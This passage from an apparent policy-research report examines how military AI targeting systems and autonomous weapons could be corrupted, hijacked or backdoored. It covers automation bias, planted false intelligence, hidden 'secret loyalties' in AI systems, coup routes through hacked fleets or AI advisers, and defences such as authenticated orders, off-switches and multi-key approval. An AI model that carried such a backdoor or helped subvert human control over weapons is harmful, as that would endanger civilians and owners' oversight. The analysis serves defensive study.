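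The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian session about 20. These studies suggest that future officers are not especially gullible when they first encounter a system, but they cannot show how much those officers would trust it after a year in which it had hardly ever been wrong.

### Evidence from the field

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automatic tracking and in the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and partly to an established practice of relying on the automatic settings by default. The organisation had set up the crews' work so that the machine's judgement came first, which is a different problem from an individual operator trusting the machine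 too much.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's use of the Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, a combat system for warships. It concludes that choices about doctrine, training and procedure can build automation bias into an organisation, and that efforts to reduce this bias can succeed without preventing every accident.

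Undue distrust of Aegis had much deadlier results in 1988, when the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Neither the Patriot accidents nor the Vincennes case involved an attack on the software.

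The evidence about Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza, is more disputed. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham how they used AI to identify suspected militants. One reported spending "20 seconds for each target" and adding only "a stamp of approval", according to Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas*. Another trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a grieving soldier, and said the machine's coldness made the work easier.

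The officers were anonymous, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the early claim that people had only seconds to decide on a strike was probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected how much certainty commanders required before a strike. The evidence suggests Israel's AI tools in Gaza served speed more than accuracy, according to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*.

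If the officers are right, Lavender is a severe case of individual reviewers no longer checking. If Kahn and colleagues are right, it resembles the Patriot accidents, because the organisation decided how far to rely on the machine. Training can help reduce the risk by making reviewers more sceptical, but it does little if the rules require them to approve anything above a certain score.

### Wider use and fewer people

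Owners who trust a system can use it with fewer staff. With Maven, a US Army corps needed only about 20 people to match a targeting cell that had over 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war, according to Kahn and colleagues. A larger staff contains more people who might notice that a target makes no sense, or refuse to take part, though most of the 2,000 probably could not have stopped a strike. Such refusals can also protect a country against a coup.

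The remaining staff have more to review. Shereshevsky illustrates the change with a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, about 180 times as many. A reviewer working ten hours a day could spend 12 minutes on each of those 50 targets. If the system found 500 a day, the reviewer would have just over a minute for each.

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that this abundance weakens restraint even if every target is lawful. The laws of war permit attacks on enemy forces but do not require an army to attack every target it finds, and armies have often held back because they lacked the capacity to do more. The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky accepts that an army in a bitter urban war might cause as much destruction without AI. But an army that tries to attack everything on its list is more likely to strike a false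 target from a corrupted system than an army that picks the few targets that matter most. Wood and colleagues mention a related objection, that decision-support systems may worsen action bias, the tendency to act when it would be better to do nothing.

Officers do not seem eager to remove people from control altogether. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to rate their trust in imaginary military AI systems with randomly varied features. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.68 when people and machines shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. It fell to 0.47 for systems that caused the most civilian deaths. These officers will help decide how the military uses AI, but they were only rating descriptions. In a war, jamming or a shortage of staff might lead them to accept more autonomy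 than their survey answers suggest.

Wider use also makes a takeover more worthwhile. In the earlier hypothetical example, a hijacker needed a 24 percent chance of success to do better than a builder. If the owner trusted the weapon enough to double the fleet, the same attempt could capture twice as many weapons. If each weapon still cost the same to build, the hijacker would need only about a 12 percent chance.

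### How long a corrupted system goes unnoticed

Suppose a decision-support system makes 1,000 recommendations and an enemy has corrupted 20 of them. Careful reviewers catch 80 percent of the corrupted ones, while reviewers who have come to trust the system catch 20 percent. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that each catch is independent of the others.

| | Careful reviewers | Trusting reviewers |
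|---|---|---|
| Corrupted recommendations caught | 16 | 4 |
| Corrupted recommendations approved | 4 | 16 |
| Chance that the first five are all approved | 0.03% | 33% |
| Average number made by the time of the first catch | 1.25 | 5 |
| Average number made by the time of the third catch | 3.75 | 15 |

Careful reviewers have a 20 percent chance of approving any one corrupted recommendation, so their chance of approving five in a row is 0.03 percent (0.2⁵). For trusting reviewers, the chances are 80 percent and 33 percent (0.8⁵). Trusting reviewers therefore approve four times as many corrupted targets, but they are about 1,000 times as likely to approve five in a row. This helps an attacker who needs only a few successes before anybody becomes suspicious.

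At Shereshevsky's rate of 50 targets a day, the system would make one corrupted recommendation a day. Careful reviewers would first catch one after little more than a day on average, and trusting reviewers after five days. But one catch may not reveal the attack, because people who trust a system are likely to treat a single bad recommendation as an ordinary mistake, reject it and carry on. If the army investigates only after the third catch, the attack lasts about four days with careful reviewers and 15 with trusting ones.

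The example overstates how many mistakes careful reviewers would catch if the enemy knows how they work. They may catch 80 percent of ordinary mistakes because those look odd, such as a tank in the middle of a lake, but an attacker would choose false targets that look normal. Reviewers who use the same screen and the same intelligence can also all miss the same thing.

### Advice as a target

By altering a list of recommended targets, an attacker can get the owner's staff to order a strike without having to tamper with a weapon. Cryptographic checks on the data link don't prevent this, because the officer's order is genuine. The attacker has less control than a hijacker would, because the staff still have to approve the strike. The method therefore works best when the false entry is plausible, such as a school listed as a barracks.

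An attacker may be able to mislead a weapon without breaking into its targeting software. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how planted intelligence or false sensor data could change what a military AI agent concludes while all its orders remain authentic. In an imagined mission, eight drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false data about a valuable target, and three drones accept it. The commander orders them to disregard it. Two obey, but the third, which has collected more of the false evidence, moves only 40 percent of its sensor time elsewhere. The commander then has to reset that drone's conclusions and trace the false source.

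Sahoo invented the mission and its numbers to illustrate a proposed set of controls, so they are not evidence about real drones. But the scenario raises the possibility that a person will recognise a false target and still fail to correct the machine, a problem the detection example leaves out.

Omissions are harder to notice than false targets. If an attacker makes the software ignore one type of missile launcher, reviewers get no recommendation about those launchers to reject. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of false targets would catch none of the ignored launchers unless somebody searched the original images independently. An army that trusts its software has little reason to do that search. The West Point experiment could not measure errors of omission, so its encouraging result does not apply to this kind of attack.

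An enemy can also benefit from destroying trust. Horowitz and Kahn cite research which found that people trust a system less once they have seen it fail, even if it is normally very reliable. An attacker could therefore corrupt a few recommendations in an obvious way and hope that the owner switches off a useful system. This would take less skill than a hidden attack because the attacker wants people to notice.

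### When trust saves lives

If a machine judges better than people do, people who overrule it will usually make matters worse, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Suppose that people working alone would wrongly approve 50 of 1,000 targets, while reviewers who trust sound software would wrongly approve 10. An attack that added the 16 corrupted recommendations from the earlier example would raise the reviewers' total to about 26, still roughly half as many mistakes as people would make alone.

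Suspicion also has drawbacks. The careful reviewers stop 12 more corrupted recommendations than the trusting ones. If that means also rejecting a tenth of the 980 sound recommendations, they miss 98 genuine targets, some of which might be missiles about to hit a city.

But errors caused by an enemy are likely to be worse than ordinary ones, because the enemy chooses them for the damage they do. In this example, trusting the software would cause more harm than working without it if each corrupted recommendation did more than 2.5 times the harm of an ordinary mistake. An attacker who could direct strikes at the owner's own troops or at a crowded hospital might easily exceed that.

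Reviewers should trust a system as much as its reliability at the task warrants, following its advice readily where it has proved better than people and checking it closely where it has not. The cadets' preference for well-tested advice was a step in this direction. But reviewers normally learn from experience only how often the system is right when nobody is attacking it.

### Why reliability is not security

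A system that works reliably in ordinary conditions may not be secure against someone who is trying to make it fail. Suppose reviewers thoroughly check 10,000 recommendations and find no errors. If future cases are like past ones, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about three in 10,000. But an enemy will make sure that future cases are different. Someone who finds one rare input that fools the software can use it repeatedly, so an error that almost never happened by chance may happen every day.

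A long record of correct recommendations can lead reviewers to check a recognition model less, but it is not evidence against a backdoor whose trigger has not yet appeared. If there was a 5 percent chance that somebody had planted such a backdoor, the chance is still 5 percent after 10,000 correct recommendations, because the model would have made the same ones with or without it. This helps an attacker who waits, because each correct recommendation makes reviewers more likely to approve the eventual false one.

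Officers may not be thinking about this difference when they say they trust a system. Lushenko varied nine features of the imaginary systems, including their precision, the civilian deaths they caused and their contribution to the mission, but not their resistance to attack. One officer raised the issue unprompted, commenting that if China had adopted the same technology, it might also have developed ways to counter it.

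Reliable software does make an attack easier to recognise, provided that reviewers still check closely enough to find the false targets. Two false targets among 50 recommendations in a day would be a good reason to investigate software that is normally wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, but would not seem unusual if it were normally wrong once in 20.

More vigilant reviewers cannot make up for software that is easy to attack. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, describes vulnerability to attack as a design problem rather than an operator problem. ARI adds that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. To learn how secure a system is, its owner needs people who deliberately try to corrupt its advice, preferably before anyone depends on it.

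## How much harm could hijacked or copied systems do?

The harm could range from one misdirected warhead to the overthrow of a government or the killing of very large numbers of people. The severity depends mainly on how many weapons are involved, how long they keep attacking, and how governments react.

### Damage before anyone can intervene

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, offers a way to compare such incidents by a weapon's "damage potential", which is the damage it could do after it starts to fail and before a person can stop it. This rises with the power and number of the weapon's munitions, its speed and range, and the time its owner needs to react. Scharre counts hacking as one cause of failure, along with software errors and human mistakes.

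Scharre compares four weapons that hunt radar transmitters and could all use the same recognition software. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar the aircrew has chosen, so an error would affect only something close to that radar. The Harpy can also hit only one wrong target, but it searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, and its owner may be unable to recall it. The other two are hypothetical reusable drones. One would need a person's approval before each shot, so that person could halt the attacks after one mistake. The other would not need approval, and might fly for 8 to 24 hours and attack wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

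A flaw shared by thousands of identical weapons could make them all fail at once and multiply the damage, whereas thousands of soldiers in the same situation are very unlikely to all make the same mistake together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 drones carry four missiles each and start firing at friendly vehicles, each drone launching one missile immediately and another every ten minutes. If the owner stops them after five minutes, they will have fired 300 missiles. That rises to 900 after 25 minutes and all 1,200 after half an hour. A hijacker could do still more damage by choosing the targets and trying to lock the owner out.

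### One weapon, or one unit

To misuse a single weapon, an attacker needs only a target within range and either a drone with suitable software or a way to hijack someone else's drone. In 2026, attackers can clearly meet these conditions with copied software. They may also be able to meet them by hijacking, although there is no confirmed case of an attacker turning an autonomous weapon against its owner.

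The physical harm is roughly that of one warhead. The experimental Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia killed three people, and the two Patriot accidents of 2003 together killed three more. Those accidents were 2 of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion of Iraq, but they did not change the course of the war. Scharre points out that the crews could stop the system afterwards, and thinks a Patriot that nobody could stop might have shot down many more friendly aircraft.

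An attacker can disable a unit without controlling any of its weapons, but has to affect many of them at about the same time. Jamming already disables piloted drones this way in Ukraine. Disabling weapons that need no radio link would take something like a corrupted update, and no such attack on an autonomous weapon is publicly known. An accident involving eight American F-22 fighters shows what one might look like. According to Scharre, all their onboard computers failed when they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Testing had missed a flaw that every aircraft shared.

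If a unit's interceptors fail during a missile attack, people may die within minutes. A weapon that stops obeying orders can also cause trouble without firing. Scharre compares it to a mad guard dog, because friendly troops would have to stay out of its way.

### An attack that looks like another state's

A small attack could do far more harm if the victim blamed the wrong state. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes how terrorists might attack a nuclear-armed state and plant evidence against its rival to try to start a war. The paper does not discuss hijacked drones, but a drone hijacked from the rival would suit this plan well because the wreckage would belong to the rival. A copied weapon might consist largely of commercial parts, which would make it less convincing evidence against a particular state but would also give investigators less help in finding the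 real attacker.

Kallenborn and Ackerman consider such plots unreliable. The victim's leaders have to react in a particular way, which is likely only when relations are already very tense. The attacker also needs them to retaliate before anybody discovers the deception. The accused state would say it had lost control of its weapon, but a guilty state would probably say the same.

The Soviet Union faced a similar problem in September 1983, when its warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Soviet officers could have used the hotline to ask the Pentagon, but the United States would have denied a real attack too. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. Satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches. Petrov also knew that the system was new, and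 an officer who had seen it work perfectly for ten years might have found it harder to doubt.

*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a more recent case, reported by CNN, in which an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report in spring 2026. The report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. Biddle argues that the incident could have led to human extinction, but that would have required many further steps, and either government could have stopped at any of them. Still, the case shows that a false report can set armed forces in motion even when a person is supervising the software, so an enemy who could plant such a report might not need to hijack a weapon.

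Some of the conditions for a dangerous misattribution exist in 2026. Nuclear-armed rivals distrust each other, and commanders act on intelligence written partly by software. But nobody has shown that they can hijack a suitable weapon at the right moment.

Autonomous weapons on patrol would add to the danger because, Scharre warns, one could attack a legitimate military target during a crisis when its owner did not yet want to fight. If both sides used such weapons, their machines might respond to each other before people understood what was happening. Scharre compares this to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices fell by nearly 10 percent within minutes, partly because trading programs reacted to one another. Stock exchanges can halt trading automatically, but nobody has the authority to pause a war. This risk is still small in 2026, because people choose the targets for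 most armed drones.

### A whole fleet turned at once

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), cyberattacks could be especially attractive to a country's enemies because they can let an attacker control the country's forces as well as disable them. Scharre calls the worst result on the battlefield "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side. A soldier who received a radio order to attack friendly troops would probably suspect a trick, but a weapon that checked only whether orders were genuine would carry out any order that passed that check.

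An attacker might be able to take over much of a force without finding a flaw in every weapon. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues that the risk depends on how few points in the command network control a decisive share of the force. In an army of people, an order passes through many officers and soldiers who can question, delay or refuse it. If one crewed aircraft directs several drones, the drones replace pilots who could have refused. If a lead drone then turns a general order into separate tasks for a swarm, it replaces another group of people who could have refused. Each step concentrates control further, so the danger grows long before an army is fully automated.

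Most armed forces are still a long way from that point. Steckler, a former American company commander, was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and other equipment. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), he says that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they controlled the whole internet and the power grid. Most American military equipment has a crew, sits behind physical security and is not connected to the internet. Today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have pilots, and people have to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

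Steckler argues against the idea that an AI system could seize military power for itself, but the same obstacles would hinder a human hacker. Plotters could get around some of these obstacles by recruiting insiders to launch the weapons. The argument is also less reassuring for an army that depends heavily on drones, as Ukraine's does.

### Four routes to a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, April 2025) is the most detailed study of what somebody could do with a captured or secretly built force. It starts from the premise that soldiers' refusal to take part is the main protection against a military coup in an established democracy, and that machines able to replace soldiers would remove that protection.

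Coup plotters might need only a small part of the armed forces. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, says that soldiers want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make everyone expect them to win, for example by occupying important buildings and announcing victory on the radio. Davidson thinks a tenth of the military could be enough if the other nine-tenths did nothing.

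Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI:

- **Flawed command structure.** Designers build the weapons to obey one person, who then orders them to seize power. A head of state may have a legal argument for demanding such obedience, and a war may leave little time for safeguards. It is also difficult to specify when a machine should refuse an order that its commander insists is lawful.
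- **Secret loyalties.** The weapons appear to obey the army but will follow someone else when told to, most likely the head of an AI company. This is a backdoor on a very large scale. AI systems that help to design their successors could pass it on, so the tampering might happen long before the army buys anything.
- **Hacking.** An outsider, or an official without the authority to command the weapons, breaks into many of them at once. The attacker uses some and disables others so that they cannot resist.
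- **Secret construction.** The plotters use AI to design and manufacture their own force. A head of state might disguise it as a personal guard, or a company might convert its automated factories to making weapons.

Hacking can give an attacker a large force only if the army has deployed autonomous weapons widely, because a hacker cannot use a tank that needs a crew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of an army's autonomous weapons share a flaw and the attacker can reach half of those. The attacker then controls 30 percent of the autonomous weapons. If these weapons provide 5 percent of the army's strength, the attacker controls only 1.5 percent of that strength. For the attacker to control a tenth of the army's strength, autonomous weapons would have to provide a third of it.

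Wide deployment is not enough by itself, because an army normally has many types of weapon with different software. The attacker therefore needs either much better hacking tools than anyone else, to find many different flaws before the owners do, or a few flaws that most of the weapons share, perhaps because one company's AI designed them. In the example, an attacker who had found a flaw in every type of autonomous weapon but could reach only half of the weapons would control that half. Autonomous weapons would then have to provide only a fifth of the army's strength.

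Plotters who secretly build their own weapons do not depend on what the army has deployed. They need AI that can do years of military research in months and run factories with almost no human workers, since workers might report the plot. Until such AI exists, building a large force takes factories and workers that a government could notice.

None of the four routes appears to be open in 2026. Forethought judged in 2025 that American forces had too few autonomous weapons for a coup by hacking, and Steckler's description of those forces suggests that this is still true. The same shortage rules out a coup through a flawed command structure or secret loyalties.

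A hacker would also face a political problem that a head of state would not. Singh's theory implies that a coup succeeds when soldiers believe that other soldiers support it. If soldiers learned that somebody had hijacked the drones on the streets, they would know that the army had not changed sides and might be more willing to resist. A president who already commanded the weapons would have a much better claim to obedience, and Davidson notes that current law might allow military robots to follow the president's instructions. A leader could also consolidate power gradually without having to hijack anything, and *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) considers gradual consolidation probably more plausible than a coup.

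### Has Mythos brought the hacking route nearer?

In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos models prompted the argument that a coup by hacking had become a near-term danger. A model that finds and exploits security flaws by itself reduces the number of skilled people a plot needs, which also makes the plot easier to hide. A small group might then disrupt important systems at a critical moment without overpowering the whole army.

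The argument is right about skill, but Mythos's success against AISI's undefended test networks does not show that it can commandeer a weapon.

Better hacking also doesn't increase the number of weapons worth hacking. In the example above, autonomous weapons provide 5 percent of the army's strength, so even an attacker who controlled all of them would have only half of the 10 percent that Davidson mentions.

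Mythos also hasn't given anyone a lasting monopoly on such hacking tools, since a rival model soon matched it and the army can use these models too. A company that has not yet released its best model is more likely to have a monopoly, but even that may not last, since Anthropic and OpenAI separately found cryptographic weaknesses.

Mythos may matter more if plotters hack the army's sources of information instead of its weapons. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell everyone that the coup already has broad support. This needs no autonomous weapons, and it exploits the expectations that Singh considers decisive. Armed forces already use AI for intelligence and planning, so this scenario is closer to present conditions than a hijacked robot army is. It would still fail if officers called one another and compared what they knew,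 but they would be less likely to do so if the adviser had always been right before.

### Mass killing with copied weapons

Someone who wanted to kill a very large number of people could copy autonomy software into cheap drones. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) conclude that such weapons are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future. They define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths in several regions of the world within a few years.

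Cost is one argument for comparing small armed drones to nuclear weapons, though not the most convincing. Anthony Aguirre estimates that small killer drones might cost as little as $100 each. If half of them hit someone and delivery doubled the cost, 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million. A North Korean nuclear warhead costs an estimated $18 million to $53 million, and the Hiroshima bomb killed at least 140,000 people. Drones therefore look somewhat more expensive per victim than nuclear weapons, but they do not require scarce nuclear material.

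These figures depend heavily on Aguirre's assumptions. By his numbers, and if every hit were fatal, killing a million people would take two million drones costing $400 million. If only one drone in 20 killed someone, because people took shelter or defenders shot the drones down, it would take 20 million drones costing $4 billion.

Maas and colleagues also doubt that anyone could get enough drones. They cite a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy only about 2,000 attack drones in the next decade, but the mass use of small armed drones in Ukraine has made that forecast obsolete. They also report that about five million civilian drones were sold in 2020, which already suggested that factories could produce enough if they switched to weapons. In 2026, getting enough drones is probably easier than getting the explosives, transporting the weapons and keeping the plan secret. A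 terrorist group would find it very hard to prepare an attack on this scale without anyone noticing. A state could do so more easily, but most states capable of it already have other ways to kill as many people.

Hijacking existing drones would avoid the cost of making them, and Maas and colleagues mention that terrorists might try it. But on Aguirre's assumptions, the hijackers would need to control two million armed drones. Most drones in a military stockpile are switched off until somebody launches them, so a hacker could not simply send them all to attack.

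If a government killed a million people in one country, that would not meet the definition of a global catastrophe, because the deaths would not extend across several regions. Maas and colleagues name genocide and mass repression among the cases that need more research. Such a government would not have to hide its factories from its own police, it could kill over several years, and its victims might have no air defences. The software is already good enough for a killer who does not care about mistakes, so the main thing missing may be a government with both the drones and the intention to use them this way.

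Destroying humanity would be far more difficult. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to start an apocalyptic war, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured thousands. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation in the near to medium term. They think biological weapons are the only existing weapons that could plausibly let terrorists do so directly, which rules out drones.

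Nuclear war between states is the more plausible way for autonomous weapons to contribute to a global catastrophe. Maas and colleagues judge the use of AI in and around nuclear forces to be considerably more dangerous than drone swarms. A single hijacked drone could therefore lead to more deaths than a million copied ones if it helped to start a nuclear war.

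## What can keep these systems under their owners' control and limit their spread?

Owners can build protection into their weapons, governments can restrict exports and agree on rules, and software suppliers can refuse some kinds of work. A cryptographic lock stops even a thief who ignores the law, but only if the owner has fitted one. A treaty restrains governments that intend to comply. Export controls restrain sellers, so they can keep a weapon from a lawless buyer who has no other source.

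### Authenticated orders

To authenticate an order, the command post attaches a short code computed from the order and a secret key. The weapon checks the code and ignores any order that fails. Each order also needs a serial number or timestamp, because an enemy who recorded a genuine order could otherwise retransmit it later.

The simplest way to authenticate orders is to give the weapon and the command post the same secret key. If the whole fleet uses one key, anyone who extracts it from a captured drone can forge orders to all the others. A separate key for each drone avoids this, but staff then have to manage thousands of keys, and a unit with the wrong ones can't use its weapons. Another solution is for the command post to sign orders digitally with a private key. The weapon holds only a public key, which can check signatures but not make them, so a captured drone contains nothing that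 helps an enemy forge orders.

Signatures can be slow to send. NIST, the American standards institute, published its main post-quantum signature standard in 2024. Signatures made with it are 2,420 to 4,627 bytes long, compared with 64 bytes for a common older method. Over a jam-resistant link that carries 2,400 bits per second (an invented figure), the longest would take about 15 seconds to send and the 64-byte one about a fifth of a second. Codes made with secret keys are much shorter, and quantum computers threaten them less, so an owner may prefer them for small drones despite the work of managing the keys.

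Authentication mainly makes it harder to commandeer a weapon by radio. It does not stop jamming. It also does not stop an intruder in the command post from sending orders, because those orders carry valid codes.

### Tamper resistance and expiry

Tamper resistance protects a weapon that has fallen into enemy hands. A drone can keep its recognition model encrypted and erase it if someone opens the casing, which makes the software harder to copy or search for flaws. It can also refuse to run software that its maker has not signed, which makes it harder for a new holder to remove the limits on targets. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, whose recognition software was readable, evidently lacked effective protection of this kind.

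These features add cost and weight, complicate repairs in the field, and may occasionally erase a working drone. Their protection is also incomplete, because the drone has to decrypt the model to use it, and a good laboratory may be able to read it then. If a laboratory had a 5 percent chance of success with each wreck, and the attempts were independent, it would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 wrecks and a 99 percent chance in 100. An army that collects downed drones every day would soon have enough wrecks to make success likely. An armed group with one captured drone would probably fail, so tamper resistance does more to keep the software from armed groups than from states.

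An expiry date limits how long a lost weapon remains useful. For example, a weapon could be designed to stop working unless its owner renews its authorisation every month. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public version of Directive 3000.09, requires a similar limit within a single mission. If a weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask its operator for further instructions.

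An expiry date works best against theft from a depot, or against a proxy that keeps its weapons after its sponsor has withdrawn support. It does little against a hijacker who needs a weapon for only ten minutes. A unit cut off from its headquarters could lose the use of its weapons when it most needs them, and an ally may not want drones that stop working if it quarrels with the seller. A new holder might defeat the limit by setting back the weapon's clock or deleting the check. Someone who copies only the recognition model into another drone avoids the expiry date.

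Limits on where a drone may fly have similar weaknesses. Manufacturers load permanent no-fly zones into civilian drones before selling them. But Rout and Kumar found few ways to enforce a new restriction, such as one around a large crowd, on a drone whose user or hijacker refuses to follow it.

### Why an off-switch is also a target

A remote off-switch lets an owner stop weapons that are malfunctioning, that an enemy has hijacked, or that should no longer attack because of a ceasefire. In one design, the weapon keeps operating until it receives a stop order, so a hijacker can keep it attacking by jamming the owner's signal. In another design, the weapon stops unless it regularly receives the owner's permission to continue. Jamming can't keep a hijacked weapon going in that case, but it can disable a weapon that is working properly.

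The better design depends on which failure would be worse. Interceptors that protect a city from missiles should probably keep working without a signal, while a drone that patrols near civilians all day should probably stop. The switch also has to be separate from the software it stops, or an intruder who alters that software may be able to disable the switch.

A switch that stops the whole fleet is an especially attractive target. An enemy who learned how to use it could disable every weapon at the start of an offensive without finding a flaw in any of them. An owner could divide 1,000 drones into ten groups with separate keys, so that an enemy who stole one key could disable only 100. To stop the whole fleet in an emergency, the owner would have to send ten orders instead of one, which seems a minor drawback.

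Removing a weapon's radio link prevents hijacking by radio but also removes the owner's means of switching the weapon off. A draft defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would, according to Arms Control Today, require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. Read strictly, these requirements seem to rule out a weapon that receives nothing after launch, so the owner would have to keep a link that an enemy can attack.

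### Varied software across a fleet

An owner can reduce the damage from a shared flaw by using different software in different weapons. In the earlier cost example, an attacker had to capture at least 143 of 1,000 advanced weapons for a $10 million takeover to be cheaper than building them. If the owner divided the fleet equally among eight independent versions of the software, a flaw in one version would expose only 125 weapons, too few for takeover to be cheaper. But if the software cost $15 million to develop, seven more versions would cost $105 million, more than the $70 million the owner paid for the entire fleet.

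Dividing a fleet among several versions makes a very large loss less likely but a small one more likely. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 weapons, and each version has a 20 percent chance of containing a flaw that the enemy finds and exploits. An owner with one version has a 20 percent chance of losing all 1,000 weapons. An owner with eight equally common versions has an 83 percent chance of losing at least 125 weapons but almost no chance of losing them all. The average loss is 200 weapons in both cases. Eight versions are therefore better for an army that could survive losing 125 weapons but not 1,000.

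This calculation assumes that separate teams make unrelated mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program for a simplified anti-missile system, and ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case much more often than they would have by chance.

Different recognition models can also share weaknesses, though the evidence is mixed. The printed umbrellas rarely fooled a second model, so using a mixture of models would have helped against them. It would have helped much less against RAND's digital attacks, whose success hardly depended on the attacker knowing the model.

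A much cheaper method is to have a computer arrange each copy of a program differently in memory. This makes some conventional software flaws harder to exploit on many weapons at once, but it does not change the recognition model's errors.

### Approval by several people

An owner can require several people to approve the largest actions, such as launching hundreds of weapons, changing the permitted types of target or updating a whole fleet. Each person signs with a separate key, and the weapon rejects the order until it has enough signatures. This check should run on the weapon itself, because an intruder who controls the headquarters software could skip one that runs at headquarters.

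The table is based on invented figures: a 10 percent chance that an intruder steals any one key, and a 90 percent chance that the owner reaches each key holder in time. All these events are assumed to be independent.

| Signatures required | Chance the intruder has enough keys | Chance the owner can issue the order in time |
|---|---|---|
| One person's | 10% | 90% |
| Both of two people's | 1% | 81% |
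| Any two of three people's | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All three people's | 0.1% | 72.9% |

Requiring any two of three signatures is safer and more dependable than relying on one person. But it takes longer, so it is unsuitable for stopping a missile that will arrive in a minute.

Requiring several key holders to sign launches above a set limit loses much of its benefit if their computers share a flaw, if they all rely on the same corrupted intelligence, or if one commander can order the others to sign. An intruder with a single key might also launch weapons in small groups to stay below the limit. Preventing this requires counting launches across the whole fleet, which an individual weapon usually can't do.

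Joint approval is one of the few technical measures that protect against insiders and coup plotters, because it again requires the consent of people who can refuse. But a head of state who personally chose all the key holders might meet little resistance, and a government that planned to use autonomous weapons against its own people would have no reason to adopt the measure.

For nuclear weapons, the Senate draft goes further and would prohibit using AI or autonomy in any decision to launch or detonate one. It would not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Under the draft, an enemy who corrupted the targeting software might therefore still influence where a nuclear weapon went, though not whether somebody launched it.

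### Testing and records

Owners can't tell whether these protections work until skilled people try to defeat them. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries" and repeated cyber tests, whichever purchasing process the Pentagon uses. The Senate draft would put similar requirements into law and make DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, responsible for them. But according to Arms Control Today, the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, after it had already lost staff.

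The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave officials 120 days to propose standard methods for testing national-security AI. It also called for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Common methods would make results easier to compare, but they can't replace testers who know a particular weapon. Attackers may also learn the standard tests and look for weaknesses the tests miss.

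Testing delays new weapons and updates, including the repairs that AI now helps owners prepare. The directive requires the owner to show, before fielding a weapon, that it can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. It also requires new tests after changes, to make sure they have not damaged critical safety features. In his letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revised directive shortened testing.

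Records can help an owner recognise an attack, though they can't prevent one. The Senate draft would require weapons to keep the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and set up a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Small incidents that look like ordinary faults to separate units may form a pattern when somebody compares them.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says that early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that a target list described as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date. There is no suggestion that an enemy altered the list. But if one had, the strike might have looked the same from outside, and investigators would have needed a record of who entered the information and when. An intruder may try to alter such records too, so the owner should store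 a copy in a separate system. An enemy who captured a weapon could also learn how it chooses targets from records left inside it.

### Directive 3000.09

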